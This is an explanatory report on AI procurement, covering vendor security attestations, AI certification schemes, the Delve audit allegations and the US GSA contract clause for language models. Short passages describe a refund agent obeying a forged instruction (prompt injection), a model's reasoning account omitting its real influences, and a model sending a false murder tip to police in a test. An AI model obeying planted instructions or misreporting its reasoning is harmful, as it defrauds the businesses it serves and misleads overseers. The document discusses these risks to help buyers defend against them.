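Few vendors pass every check. The help-desk vendor, for example, might not offer the retailer a way to export a record of staff logins. The retailer can refuse to buy, or it can record an exception that states the gap, the substitute protection, who accepts the risk and when the exception expires. The expiry date gives the retailer a reason to look at the gap again.

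Security, privacy and legal reviewers each approve their part, and a budget holder accepts the remaining risk and signs. A year later the security team reads the vendor's new attestation report, checks the exceptions, and asks about incidents and new subcontractors. It also moves the vendor to a higher risk tier if the software now holds more sensitive data.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish

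The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, created SOC 2, a report that only a licensed accountant may issue. It can address five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA's Amy Pawlicki explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that an examination can cover any combination of these, which is one reason the institute objects to "SOC 2 certified". Two vendors with SOC 2 reports may have been examined on different subjects.

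There are two types of SOC 2 report. Buyers often accept a certificate for ISO 27001, an international security standard, in place of a SOC 2 report, although the certificate establishes something different.

| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | In the accountant's opinion, the vendor described its system fairly and had designed suitable controls by a given date | Whether anybody carried out the controls |
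| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same, and the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months | Subjects and systems outside the examination, and everything after the period |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body found that the vendor runs a security management system that meets the standard, within a stated scope | How well each control worked, since the certificate contains no test results |

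To test the control on departing employees for a Type 1 report, the accountant checks that the vendor has a sensible procedure for closing their accounts. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also picks a sample of employees who left and checks when their accounts were closed. If the procedure fails for 5% of departing employees and the accountant picks 25, the chance that the sample contains no failures is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. A properly conducted examination can therefore miss a fault of that size.

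An ISO 27001 auditor mainly checks whether the vendor assesses its security risks, chooses controls to match, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The auditor also samples the controls, but the certificate doesn't show the results. The certificate lasts three years, normally with a smaller audit each year. A buyer should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the vendor lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving others out.

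Both documents can leave out something the retailer depends on. An ISO 27001 certificate may cover one office but not the product the retailer is buying. A SOC 2 report may exclude the company that hosts the vendor's servers. The report also lists controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, such as closing the accounts of their own former staff. If the retailer doesn't read that list, it may rely on a control that nobody is operating.

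### What the AI additions cover

The standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the management-system approach to AI. It requires a company to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and keep improving. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, the standard "demonstrates that the management system exists". CSA has a reason to stress the standard's limits, since it promotes its own controls as the supplement, but the description is accurate because a company could run an excellent management system and still sell a mediocre model.

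CSA's supplement is the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for cloud-based AI. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, four more objectives than the July 2025 original, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). CSA built it on its older Cloud Controls Matrix, which already had 17 of the domains, and added Model Security. The security company Tripwire also counts the domain for supply chains, transparency and accountability as specific to AI, but the cloud matrix has a domain with nearly the same name. Much of an AI review under this matrix is therefore a cloud security review, with questions about encryption, data centres and staff that the retailer's security team will recognise.

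The controls in both frameworks fall roughly into three groups:

| Concern | AI Controls Matrix | ISO/IEC 42001 | What a good result would establish about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data security and privacy, encryption | Origin, quality and preparation of data | The supplier has rules for protecting and deleting customers' messages |
| Behaviour | Model security | Testing and monitoring of AI systems | The supplier tests its models for known weaknesses |
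| Management process | Governance, risk and compliance, staff, audits | Policy, responsibilities, internal audit, management review | Somebody at the supplier is in charge of AI risk |

Some domains fit more than one group. Access management, for example, limits both the data an agent can read and the actions it can take.

The behaviour group is the least useful to a buyer. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define how it will test its systems, but sets no maximum error rate. A supplier could in principle hold a certificate even if its model followed one in five planted instructions, provided the supplier had run the test, recorded the result and accepted the risk under its own procedure. The retailer therefore needs to see the test result, preferably from tests it has run itself.

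Vendors use a questionnaire called the AI-CAIQ to report how they meet the AI Controls Matrix, and CSA publishes their answers in a registry through its STAR for AI programme. At Level 1, the vendor assesses itself. It can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, CSA's automated grading service, to earn a further badge. When CSA introduced this service for its ordinary cloud questionnaire, members could resubmit as often as they liked and other vendors up to ten times, according to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025). The badge doesn't show buyers whether a vendor that passed after several attempts had fixed its controls or only improved its explanations.

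Level 2 adds an outside audit. The version launched in November 2025 required vendors to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to qualify (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* now lists four routes: ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, the two together, or SOC 2, each combined with an AI-CAIQ that has passed the automated grading.

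All four routes lead to the same Level 2 badge, so a vendor can now display it without an audit of its AI management system. This makes the badge easier to earn for a vendor that already has an ISO 27001 certificate, but harder for buyers to interpret. The retailer should ask which route the vendor took and whether an auditor tested the AI controls or the vendor only described them in the questionnaire.

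The questionnaire is also useful without a badge because it assigns responsibility for each control under a shared model, as the audit firm Linford & Co explains in *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*. A refund agent may depend on a cloud host, a model supplier and an application vendor, each of which might assume that another keeps the logs. The retailer can check the entries for controls that all of them have left to someone else.

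The AICPA is also revising SOC 2 and is taking comments on the proposed criteria until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the revision to cover AI. The AICPA is also piloting a separate certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

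In the meantime, an accountant can include AI in an ordinary SOC 2 examination if the vendor puts it in scope. Of the SOC 2 categories, processing integrity comes closest to covering how the AI behaves. It concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation. The accountant might test whether the vendor evaluates every new model before releasing it. The examination still wouldn't cover the instructions the retailer writes for its own agent.

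### Procurement review beside the three AI controls

| | Procurement review | Release gate | Action gate | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people examine | The vendor and its controls | One version of the system with the buyer's tools and data | One tool call | What the system did |
| What counts as evidence | Questionnaire, attestation report, penetration test summary, contract | Data-flow description and test results | The exact call and facts from the company's own systems | Logs and approvals, checked against outside records |
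| Who decides | Specialist reviewers, then a budget holder | An accountable official, advised by an independent reviewer | A fixed rule, a classifier or an authorised person | An auditor or investigator |
| When | Before signing, then usually once a year | Before first use | Before the call runs | From minutes to years afterwards |
| What triggers a new look | Renewal, a breach, or a change in the data the vendor holds | A new model, tool, data source or spending limit | The next call that the policy covers | An alert, a complaint, a mismatch or a random sample |

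A company that already assigns software to risk tiers can use the same tiers for AI if it also considers what the system can do. Under the retailer's existing rules, an agent that reads only the public product catalogue would go in the low tier, because it holds no personal data and the shop can manage without it. If the same agent can offer discounts, a customer might talk it into selling a $900 sofa for $90. The agent should then move up a tier, whatever data it holds, because it can commit the company's money.

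Separation of duties carries over to AI almost unchanged, because the employee who wants the help-desk software already can't approve its security. The evidence file from the purchase also becomes more useful when it is kept with the agent's own records. If the supplier said in its questionnaire that it deletes messages after 30 days, and an investigator finds a message from months earlier in the supplier's systems, the retailer can prove that the answer was wrong.

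Recorded exceptions may suit agents even better than they suit ordinary software. Suppose the retailer has tested its agent only in English, but some customers write in Spanish. It could let the agent answer those customers if a person approves every refund and a named executive accepts the risk. The exception should expire on a fixed date or when the model changes, whichever comes first.

A yearly review is a poor fit for AI systems because the supplier can replace the model between reviews. If a supplier's SOC 2 report covers the twelve months to 30 September 2026 and the supplier replaces its model on 10 December, the next report, covering the period to September 2027, arrives in November 2027, eleven months after the change. Even then, it may establish only that the supplier followed its procedure for replacing models.

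Ordinary software also changes between reviews, sometimes every week, and buyers have long accepted this. But when programmers change the button that prints a receipt, they can usually identify which parts of the program the change could affect. A new model may handle every customer's message slightly differently, including messages that the old model handled well. AI systems can also change quickly. OpenAI replaced the reviewer in its coding agent within three weeks of the Trajectory Labs test. The retailer therefore can't wait until the yearly review to rerun its release tests.

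The supplier's auditor also can't examine what the buyer builds. Two shops might buy the same agent and receive the same clean SOC 2 report, but one lets the agent refund up to $100 to the original card, while the other gives it a manager's login and unrestricted use of a browser. Nearly all the difference in risk comes from the shops' own decisions. SOC 2 reports address a milder form of this problem in ordinary software by listing the controls that customers are expected to operate. With an agent, those controls may include the permissions, the instructions, the approval rules and the daily check of the logs, so the retailer should make a named employee responsible for each one.

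The third difficulty is that AI can arrive without a purchase. Suppose the help-desk vendor adds a feature that drafts replies and switches it on for every customer. The retailer signs nothing, so nobody fills in an intake form, but its customers' messages may now go to a model supplier that the security team has never assessed. The vendor may announce the new subcontractor in an email to the lawyers who negotiated the data processing agreement, and they may see no reason to forward it. If a later update lets the feature issue refunds, the retailer will have acquired an agent that never went through a release gate.

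The retailer can prevent most of this by treating a new AI feature as a new purchase. It can ask vendors to leave such features off until an administrator enables them, and check the settings of its high-tier software every few months in case a vendor has turned one on anyway.

### The refund agent in both reviews

To see how much the reviews overlap, imagine that the refund agent has seven problems:

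| Problem | Procurement review | AI controls |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier keeps messages for two years | Finds it in the questionnaire or contract | The release review finds it when tracing the data |
| The supplier often leaves former employees' accounts open | Probably finds it in a Type 2 report | Miss it |
| The supplier hasn't fixed a serious flaw in its website | Finds it if the penetration test summary includes it | Miss it |
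| The agent works through a manager's login | Misses it, because the retailer set it up | The release review finds it |
| The agent obeys a fake note from head office | Misses it | The injection test finds it if a tester tries something similar |
| A swindler requests forty refunds of $15 | Misses it | The action gate holds the seventh request |
| A new model overpays customers by $200 a day | Misses it | A daily check of refunds finds it |

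Only the retention problem appears in both reviews, so the retailer should ask the supplier about data once and share the answers. It still needs both reviews, because each finds serious faults that the other misses. Without the procurement review, the retailer could connect an agent that passes all its tests to a supplier whose former employees can read customers' messages. The agent tests are needed to find out whether a fraudster could take the retailer's money by forging a note, which could happen even with a well-run supplier.

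It makes sense to do the procurement review before testing, since an agent may not be worth testing if its supplier insists on keeping messages for two years. But if the retailer signs a three-year contract before running its own tests, it may have to pay for an agent it can't safely use. It can avoid this by negotiating a trial with invented customers and no real money, and signing only after the agent passes.

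### Do good answers predict good security?

Some evidence suggests that questionnaires contain useful information. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Companies that reported using automated methods to harden their systems, by removing unneeded functions and locking down settings, were nearly six times less likely to have had a cyber incident. Those that used multi-factor authentication throughout, which requires more than a password to log in, were only about 1.4 times less likely. A reviewer who adds up the "yes" answers gives both measures the same weight.

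Simple certificates may help too. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for basic security, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Neither this figure nor Marsh McLennan's comes from an experiment. Companies that harden their systems or get a certificate are probably more careful in other ways, so the controls may explain only part of the difference.

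A 2011 study of website privacy seals by the economist Benjamin Edelman found the reverse. Sites with a seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He attributed this to adverse selection: dubious sites gain more from a seal than sites people already trust, and the standards weren't strict enough to keep the dubious ones out. Consumer websites of that period differ greatly from business software, but a software vendor also chooses and pays its assessor, and an unknown vendor has the most to gain from a badge.

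None of these studies covers SOC 2 or the AI certificates, and STAR for AI Level 2 is only a year old, so there has been little time to record outcomes. A buyer can reasonably treat the certificates as a sign of effort, but has no data showing that agents from suppliers who hold one have fewer incidents.

### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, an American start-up that helped companies prepare for security audits, of faking the results. The group's members said they worked for Delve's clients. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and passed the reports to firms that signed them without real checks. It also alleges that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and let them publish a web page showing a full set of security measures before doing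 any of the work.

*SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) relays the allegation that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied wrongdoing and said the posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, a move Delve's other founder described as parting ways.

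The accusers are anonymous and the company disputes their account, so the details need caution. Similar wording doesn't prove fraud, since accountants follow a standard format, but identical risk assessments and test results for hundreds of businesses would be much harder to explain innocently. The accusers also admit that their own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. If that is true, the vendor's own staff helped to mislead its customers.

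Delve's pricing should have worried any buyer. DeepDelver's company says Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have covered the work at $30 an hour.

Complaints about template reports predate the Delve story. In February, *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, in the Journal of Accountancy, quoted Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, who said that any five reports from some sellers were the same apart from the client's logo. O'Brien's firm competes with the cheap sellers, and the AICPA publishes the magazine. Pawlicki says that most service organisations hire credible firms and do the work properly.

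A customer would have had trouble spotting the copies. SOC 2 reports go only to readers with a business reason to see them, so the retailer normally sees one report from each vendor and can't tell whether a hundred others share its test results. In May 2026 the AICPA warned its peer reviewers, accountants who inspect one another's firms, that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. It suggested that reviewers who see signs of elevated risk compare several, often about five. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, explains that the reviewer should treat the work as failing professional standards if the reports have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because the firm didn't tailor its work.

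A buyer with many vendors can make a similar comparison when two of them use the same accounting firm. It can also look up the firm's licence and peer review results, and check that the tests described in the report fit the vendor's actual system. If the accountant mostly asked the vendor's staff whether the controls worked, without inspecting any records, the report is little better than the questionnaire.

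### The case for keeping the paperwork

Even a weak questionnaire gives the retailer some protection. A vendor with no backups has to admit it, lie or leave the answer blank, and the retailer can act on any of these. Without the question, a salesperson has no reason to mention backups.

False statements about security can also be expensive. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber insurance policy because the manufacturer had overstated in its application how widely it used multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. Accountants who sign SOC 2 reports without doing the work risk their licences. But the research firm IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face regulatory exposure themselves. The retailer should therefore keep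 a record of how it checked a report, along with the report itself.

The strongest argument for independent audit reports is probably that many customers can use the same one. Suppose a supplier has 500 business customers and each would need 20 hours to inspect its staff accounts, backups and data centres. Separate inspections would take 10,000 hours, and the supplier would have to let 500 outside teams into its systems. If one accounting firm spends 400 hours on the examination and each customer spends two hours reading the report, the total is 1,400 hours. A small shop that could not inspect the supplier itself also gets the same evidence as a bank.

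The saving applies only to what is the same for every customer. All 500 customers can share one examination of the supplier's backups, but only the retailer has its particular refund tool, approval rules and standing instructions. It should spend most of the 18 hours it saves testing those.

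## What contracts add: the US government's clause for language models

If a supplier's answer to the security questionnaire turns out to be false, the retailer's options depend mainly on the contract. Many commercial contracts include a clause making the signed document the whole agreement, so the supplier's earlier answers may not be binding. The retailer might still have a claim for misrepresentation, but a breach of contract is usually easier to prove. The retailer can avoid the problem by attaching the questionnaire to the contract and having the supplier promise that the answers are true and will stay true.

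The supplier also generally has no duty to tell the retailer that it has replaced the model unless the contract creates one.

The US government has the same problem on a larger scale. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use to buy products, including software. Under the standard terms in Koses's *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), a GSA memo, a vendor can't make material changes to its own terms after signing unless the government agrees, so it can't, for example, raise its prices by editing a web page. But a vendor can replace a model without changing its terms. GSA's clause 552.239-7001, in force since 19 October 2026, also covers changes to the model.

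### Three versions in seven months

GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It applied to any contract for AI capabilities. It banned foreign AI systems, gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and required commercial efforts to keep the AI free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April after vendors objected.

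Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the draft addressed real gaps in agencies' power to test AI, find out who supplied its parts and leave a vendor. But she argued in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026) that GSA had overloaded a single clause with buyer protections, sourcing rules and political conditions.

GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June that covered only large language models processing government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to vendors, including protection for material they created before the contract, an exception for trade secrets, and a written warning with time to fix a problem before the government could terminate for cause. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed a narrower licence and a move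 towards risk-based screening of foreign ownership.

More than 75 comments followed over the summer. GSA announced the final text on 28 September, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described what had changed. These are the main differences between the three versions:

| | March draft | June draft | In force since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data | Those in which the government buys a product with a language model as a material feature |
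| Foreign AI | Banned | Screened according to risk | Foreign-control requirements, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Political neutrality | A list of "Unbiased AI Principles" | Principles kept | List removed; reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Who else must comply | Every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Companies in four defined roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
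| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of decommissioning costs | All reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

The clause is a class deviation, an approved departure from GSA's published regulation that applies to a whole class of contracts. It works as policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal rule. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but has given no date.

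New solicitations must include the clause. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, may also add it to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", which in contract law means each side gives something in return. Two agencies using the same chatbot could therefore have different rights for years if one bought it in September and the other in November.

### Which purchases the clause covers

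The final version of the clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar system and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause is automatically deleted from a contract if the contractor uses language models only in its internal systems.

The narrower scope answers one of the vendors' complaints. The June draft's coverage depended on whether a language model "processed" government data, a term that *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026) called ambiguous. A consultancy could have come under the clause because an employee used a chatbot to tidy up meeting notes. But under the narrower scope, if the employee pastes an agency's confidential document into the consultancy's own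 chatbot, the clause will apparently not apply unless the contracting officer has said otherwise, although the document is just as exposed. The agency would have to rely on other confidentiality terms.

The clause expressly covers document and productivity tools that include a language model. An agency buying help-desk software with an AI feature for drafting replies would therefore get the clause's protections if that feature were a material part of the product.

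### Who owns the data

Under the March text, the government owns what it puts into the model, what comes out, and anything the vendor builds specially for it, such as a model fine-tuned on government documents. The vendor keeps its underlying model and may use government data to perform the contract and provide support, but not to train or improve models for other customers or to plan its sales. The June draft also restricted vendors' use of government data (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*).

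The final version mostly settles disputes about what these categories cover. It gives vendors clearer ownership of material they developed independently, and does not count technical information generated by the system as part of the government's outputs. Companies that provide hosting, security or maintenance may see government data "only to the extent necessary" for the contract.

Technical records can still reveal what an agency is doing. Suppose an agency that normally asks a chatbot about 20 shipping companies a week asks about 900 in one night, all of them using the same port. Someone who sees only the number of searches and the name of the port might guess that an investigation is under way. The final clause calls such records "government usage context" because they result from the government's use of the model and, individually or together, reveal how the government works or support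 a material inference about its non-public activities.

Tillipman had proposed a similar test at GSA's listening session in July. Writing in Lawfare about the June draft, she also complained that nothing required a contractor to record how it had classified its data, which rule it had applied or what it had left out. An agency can ask for existing documents, but it won't ask about decisions it doesn't know the contractor made. The new definition sets a boundary for contractors, but an agency can't tell from the definition alone whether they kept to it.

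When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data and custom work, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and a vendor that deletes only the uploaded files might leave them behind. The March draft required the contractor to certify the deletion, while the final version requires written documentation. This may be because GSA's own regulation restricts when the agency may demand certifications.

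An agency should export any records it may need before this deletion. Otherwise, a vendor following the contract could delete part of the agency's audit trail.

### Notice of violations and changes

A contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, such as a subcontractor training a model on an agency's documents. The March draft also required the contractor to report confirmed or suspected security incidents within 72 hours, then give daily updates until it had resolved them.

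The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model's output more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse, or weakens the model's safety guardrails or limits on its behaviour. The notice must explain the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what harm the evaluation found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may get no advance warning, as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for companies that buy AI.

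Under the same term, the furniture retailer could lose thousands of dollars before learning of a problem. Suppose its supplier replaces the model on 1 March, discovers on 20 March that the new one overpays customers by $200 a day, and tells the retailer on 27 March. The retailer has lost about $5,200 by then, though the supplier has met its deadline. A supplier that never tested the new model would have nothing to report. The retailer should therefore also require the supplier to test each new version before using it, and should keep comparing its own refunds with the payment processor's statement.

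The clause provides for advance access to the replacement when a vendor retires a model. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The agency can then run the same cases through both and compare the results. If another company controls the model, the contractor can't keep it running after that company switches it off, so the contractor only has to pass on the company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes available.

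Zava gives a current example. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Those 61 days are enough for a 30-day comparison if the buyer starts promptly. But OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, which customers use to test models, to shut down on 30 November too. A buyer that relied on Evals might have had to rebuild its tests before it could compare anything.

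The clause requires notice only to the government buyer. Anthropic's false murder tip went to a website run by the Philadelphia police, who waited 81 days to hear about it. A contract like this would not have required anyone to tell them, because they had not bought the model for that test.

### Testing, suspension and the cost of leaving

The government may run its own automated tests on the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. Testing the live system matters because a demonstration copy may use a different model, instructions or filters. Under the March draft, the government could also keep its test questions secret, which would make it harder for a vendor to tune a product to the test.

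Agencies may test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else they choose. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose products give answers they dislike.

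GSA could not drop the subject entirely, because a 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The final clause no longer lists the principles, but vendors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the clause leaves officials some room to pressure a vendor, but much less than the first draft did.

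The new right to suspend use at any time makes the remaining vagueness matter more. In June, the government could suspend a model only until the vendor had dealt with the performance problem. Now a vendor can lose its users over a test it had no way to prepare for. But the broader power is useful to agencies in an emergency. If an agent starts sending benefit payments to the wrong people, an official can stop it before resolving any dispute about the cause.

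Leaving a vendor can be expensive because the agency may have to move its data, rebuild its connections and retrain its staff. The March draft made contractors pay all reasonable decommissioning costs if the government terminated the contract for breaking the unbiased AI principles. The final clause caps the contractor's share of these costs at 25% of the affected order's value when the government terminates for cause. If an agency spends $700,000 on closing down a $2 million order, the vendor pays at most $500,000 and the agency pays at least $200,000, even though the vendor was at fault. The cap makes the risk easier for a small vendor to insure or absorb.

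### Logs and human approval

For agents, the final clause requires a summary of the intermediate actions the system recorded, the model that handled each request, the sources it consulted and the human reviewers who had access. The contractor must make this summary and an administrative audit trail available through a documented software interface. GSA warns in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which matches the evidence that a model's account of its reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

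The duty applies only to functions that the system performs and records. A supplier could therefore comply even if its logs leave out the amount of each refund. If a required capability doesn't exist when the contract is awarded, the contractor may develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an alternative in the meantime. Zava suggests retrieving one of these summaries during a pilot to see what is missing, and an agency should do so before it signs a multi-year contract.

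GSA's March text required contractors to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. If nobody noticed the incident, the 90 days would not have started. The text set no general retention period, whereas the EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

The March draft also required contractors to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A vendor could meet this with a stop button and a readable log. The draft did not require anyone to approve an agent's actions beforehand, and neither Zava nor Will describes such a requirement in the final clause. An agency that wants a person to approve every payment above a certain amount should require that approval step in its order and state who pays to build it.

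### Passing the duties to subcontractors

The company that signs with the government often doesn't run the model. It might build a chatbot on a second company's model, hosted on a third company's servers. A promise by the first company does little to protect the government's data if the third is free to keep it. Flow-down therefore requires the main contractor to include certain duties in its contracts with subcontractors.

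In June, GSA assigned these duties by role to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Vendors objected that some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have no contact with the contractor. PSC called it unworkable to pass the duties down to these developers, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology companies, asked for an exemption for developers of open models. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

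GSA largely adopted that principle. A company now counts as a subcontractor only if it both supplies something for the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never receives the data, so it does not have to accept any duties. This seems right, since the developer's signature would not have made the data any safer.

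The rules on foreign control are less clear. A contractor need not pass them down for a fully open model, whose developer publishes the code and training data as well as the parameters, or for other open-source components. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, but a developer that only published its model's parameters may not count as a subcontractor, and it is then unclear who would accept the duty. The contractor will probably have to check the model's origin itself.

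The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It shows compliance through the contract terms it passes on to subcontractors, their attestations and records of its own checks. Apart from the government's tests, much of the evidence therefore consists of statements by the companies under review. These statements have the same weakness as answers to a security questionnaire, but a false one now breaches a contract.

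Industry remains divided over the final clause. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a group of technology companies, sees many improvements but thinks parts of the clause could still keep companies out of the government market. GSA's spokesperson replied that the agency had used the comments to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify definitions and make the clause more workable for commercial companies. The changes to scope and flow-down fit that description better than the broader right to suspend does.

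### May a vendor limit what the government does?

The licence for "any lawful Government purpose" caused a different kind of dispute. Under the March draft, an AI system could not refuse a request because of its vendor's "discretionary policies", although the vendor did not have to retrain the model. For example, if a vendor prohibited the use of its model to compile profiles of protesters, it would apparently have had to switch off any separate filter that enforced the policy, but it could have left the model alone if it had learned in training to decline. The vendor could depart from this default only if the agency agreed to different licence terms for a particular order.

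Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discussed the draft alongside the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

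The case for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a company that can veto a lawful operation takes over part of that decision without answering to voters. The military could also come to depend on a model that its vendor can alter or withdraw.

A vendor can answer that its model may not be reliable enough for some lawful uses, and that the vendor is well placed to know this. Laws on surveillance may also predate software that can read millions of messages. If the vendor states its limits before anyone signs, the Pentagon can reject them and buy from somebody else, which is a milder response than punishing the vendor for asking.

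The courts have so far ruled once for each side. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

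The majority's concern applies to almost any vendor that hosts and updates its own model. Even a vendor that accepts every lawful use could weaken the model by accident or change it overnight. Notice of changes, time with the replacement and tests of the live system address that risk more directly than a licence without restrictions. They can't help if a vendor refuses to support an operation already under way, so the Pentagon has a reason to settle permitted uses before it relies on a model.

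Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA's June draft dropped the earlier ban on refusals based on vendor policies, and PSC described the draft's licence as narrower than before. But the final clause still overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, despite objections to such overrides that the law firm Alston & Bird recorded at the July listening session. A vendor that wants a restriction to last should therefore negotiate it into the order, where the agency has to accept or reject it openly, rather than rely on a usage policy on a website.

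### The EU's model clauses

Public buyers in Europe can use the EU model contractual AI clauses, which a network of public buyers publishes with the European Commission's support. The network updated them in March 2025 to fit the AI Act. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for other AI.

Under the full version, the supplier promises to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data governance, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy. A city that buys software to rank job applicants could use this version to bind the supplier now, although the Act's own duties don't start until December 2027. The city could use the light version for a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection.

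GSA makes no such distinction. Its clause applies to both systems if they process government data, because it is mainly meant to protect the government as a customer. The EU clauses focus more on the people a system affects, though they also limit how a supplier may use the buyer's data. The EU clauses are voluntary and leave payment, liability and general intellectual property terms to the main contract, so a city that wants a 25% cap or a right to suspend the system without giving a reason has to negotiate it separately.
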